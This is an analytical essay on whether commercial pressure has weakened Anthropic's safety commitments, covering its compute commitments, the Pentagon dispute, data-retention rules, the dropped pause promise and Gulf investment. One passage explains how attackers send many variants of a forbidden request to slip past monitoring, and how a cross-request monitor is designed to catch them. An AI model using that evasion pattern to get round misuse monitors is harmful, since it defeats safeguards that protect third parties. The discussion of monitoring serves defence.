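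## Does commercial pressure weaken Anthropic's safety commitments?

Anthropic says it sells AI to make AI safe. It argued in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. Training them costs billions of dollars, and selling access is a way to raise the money. A successful company can also influence others, because rivals copy its practices and lawmakers ask its advice. The obvious objection is that each new Claude model pushes rivals to release something better, so the benefits of the research and influence have to outweigh the harm from faster AI development.

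Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that commercial success brings competitive pressure, and that the company must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires it.

Anthropic also claims that safety helps to sell Claude. Daniela Amodei said at a Wired event in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product. That is plausible for safeguards that protect the customer, since no bank wants an agent that leaks its files. But a safeguard that stops someone from using Claude to design a pathogen protects people other than the customer, who may notice only the inconvenience.

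### The spending commitments

In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion of commitments to buy cloud computing. Kahn reports that at least $389.9 billion of that is with Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Anthropic must pay much of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

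Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and the share sale then brought in about $79 billion before fees. Together these would cover roughly a quarter of the commitments. Most of the rest has to come from customers, many of whom can leave at short notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic says in the prospectus. It also has to forecast demand, because it arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

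Mowshowitz found another source of pressure in the prospectus. In his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Many safety researchers consider recursive self-improvement the most dangerous stage of AI development, because people would have less time to check each new model.

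The pressure is therefore real, and Anthropic itself describes much of it. The best evidence of whether it has changed what Anthropic does comes from decisions in which money and principle conflicted.

### Sales that Anthropic refused

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms based in China or in other countries it does not serve. It already refused to sell within China, but Chinese groups could still buy through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the security services, and that the companies could use Claude for military work or to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $200 million was 5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July 2025, and the company was making heavy losses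 that year.

Anthropic lost revenue from the ban, but a skeptic would argue that the ban also protected its product, since a rival without an account finds it harder to train a model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic had less to gain from its dispute with the Pentagon. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In a public statement on February 26, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. He also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic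 knew of the threat when it refused.

The Pentagon carried it out, restricting its own use of Claude and its contractors' use on defense work. Anthropic sued on March 9. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in court filings that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue might be at risk from defense work alone. The total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*.

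The larger figure depended on how customers interpreted the designation. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, though most legal experts thought the law did not support this. At a hearing the next day, Anthropic's lawyer said more than 100 enterprise customers had expressed doubts about continuing and a financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, according to ArcaMax.

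Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that the designation was doing it serious harm, so it had reason to give a high estimate. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, and any lost sales don't show up in that growth. But Anthropic could not have known in February, when its run rate was $14 billion, that its revenue would grow so much.

The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's response. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one legal designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which rests on a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk. Officials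 had complained that a private supplier was trying to dictate military policy. The dispute is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor, because even by the officials' account the company put its own limits ahead of a customer's money. However, it concerned only two uses by one customer, and does not show whether Anthropic would hold back a model that all its customers wanted.

### The data-retention rule for Fable

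Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological misuse. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required prompts and answers from both to be stored for 30 days. The rule affected organizations with "zero data retention" agreements, which otherwise prevent storage of their prompts and answers. It changed nothing for consumers, whose data Anthropic already kept.

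*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives Anthropic's reason for the rule. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. Each looks minor alone, so a monitoring system can detect the pattern only by comparing them. Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.

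The data retention rule deterred buyers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus, and he lists it among the reasons for the weak third quarter. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue.

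Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers, including large US banks. A customer can store the data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems scan it. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

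The new system can still compare requests over time, which is the main safety benefit. It works well if a thief has stolen a customer's password, because the customer wants to know. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organization responsible.

The interim arrangement is harder to defend. Anthropic had said in June that it needed to keep data to detect some attacks, but it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the replacement was ready. These customers may have been low-risk institutions, but Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how it decided who was eligible. There is good evidence here that customers' objections led Anthropic to suspend a safeguard for some of them and then produce a version they could accept.

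### The promise to pause

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said the policy would require a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. The May 2025 version specified that if a model required a higher security standard that Anthropic could not yet meet, Anthropic would not train equally or more capable models until it met the standard.

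Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now says it will delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay would last only as long as the lead. Under the earlier text, Anthropic had to stop whether or not it was ahead, except that it might decide to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

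Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. The new policy similarly argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to obtain outside reviews of some of them. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that the change showed that methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He worried that danger could now increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

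A long pause would be very expensive for Anthropic. Most of its revenue comes from its newest models, so within a year it would be selling mostly outdated ones while still paying for computing power. Anthropic gave no figure for the revenue at stake.

Anthropic could have used Kaplan's argument in 2023, when it made the promise and had little revenue to lose. By 2026 the competition was closer, governments had not imposed the rules Anthropic had hoped for, and the business was far larger. It's hard to say how much each of these mattered, particularly because the rivals Anthropic worries about on safety grounds also compete for its customers. The commitment is clearly weaker, and commercial pressure is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that Anthropic would have kept the promise without that pressure.

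### Money from the Gulf

The evidence about Gulf investment is more direct. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi money on national-security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He said he was not thrilled that this would probably enrich "dictators". But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wrote that keeping bad people from ever benefiting from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

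Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, helped lead another in February 2026. Critics called this hypocritical, since Amodei had long argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. He replied in the memo that Anthropic would accept only financial stakes that gave investors no control, and that he still opposed building large AI data centers in the region. He also acknowledged that investors can gain informal influence if a company hopes for more of their money later.

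By Amodei's own account, the need for money changed Anthropic's decision in this case. Anthropic gave up a principle about who should profit from AI. The decision did not change the safeguards on any model, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic would release a dangerous model for money.

### Customers who broke the rules

Customers that Anthropic found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is roughly ten times the value of the Pentagon contract.

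The percentage does not show that Anthropic knowingly sold to people doing dangerous things, because Anthropic identified the violations later and some breaches of its commercial terms, such as reselling access, may harm nobody. It covers revenue from these customers, not just from their violations, so it may include legitimate use. But it omits violators whom Anthropic never caught. A fairer test would be how quickly Anthropic cut off the customers it caught, which the percentage does not measure.

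The disclosure establishes a conflict of interest. Anthropic warns in the amended filing that stricter enforcement may reduce revenue and growth, though it says the size and timing of any reduction are uncertain.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic's legal structure limits what shareholders can demand. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic can weigh the public's interest against such an offer.

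An investor who bought every share on the stock market still could not replace Anthropic's board, because two arrangements control who sits on it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

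These arrangements can stop investors from ordering Anthropic to drop a safeguard. But they don't reduce the $895 billion of commitments, and founders who want to stay at the frontier need customers as much as other managers do. The trust may also be less independent than it looks, since Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

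Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with public benefit, but experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware law allows only shareholders with a sufficiently large stake to sue over how directors strike that balance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

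### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Mowshowitz mainly complains that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company in its prospectus. He says the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Nolan, however, noticed that it explicitly warns of "existential risks to society". Mowshowitz's complaint also implies that Anthropic would sacrifice more for safety than it tells investors. If so, the company may be safer than its prospectus suggests, but its new shareholders may later resist sacrifices they weren't told to expect.

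Other critics think that working at Anthropic is a mistake. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit.

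Anthropic does not deny the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The company usually argues that others would build the same systems with less care, and that its example improves the industry. As evidence, it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. But Anthropic had also hoped its rules on pausing would restrain competitors, and in 2026 it cited those competitors as the reason for relaxing them.

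Bengio wants staff to leave Anthropic, but they also have some power over it while they stay. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that morale could fall and employees could leave if they come to feel the company is not living up to its values. Many of them joined because of its safety mission, so abandoning that mission would also hurt its business.
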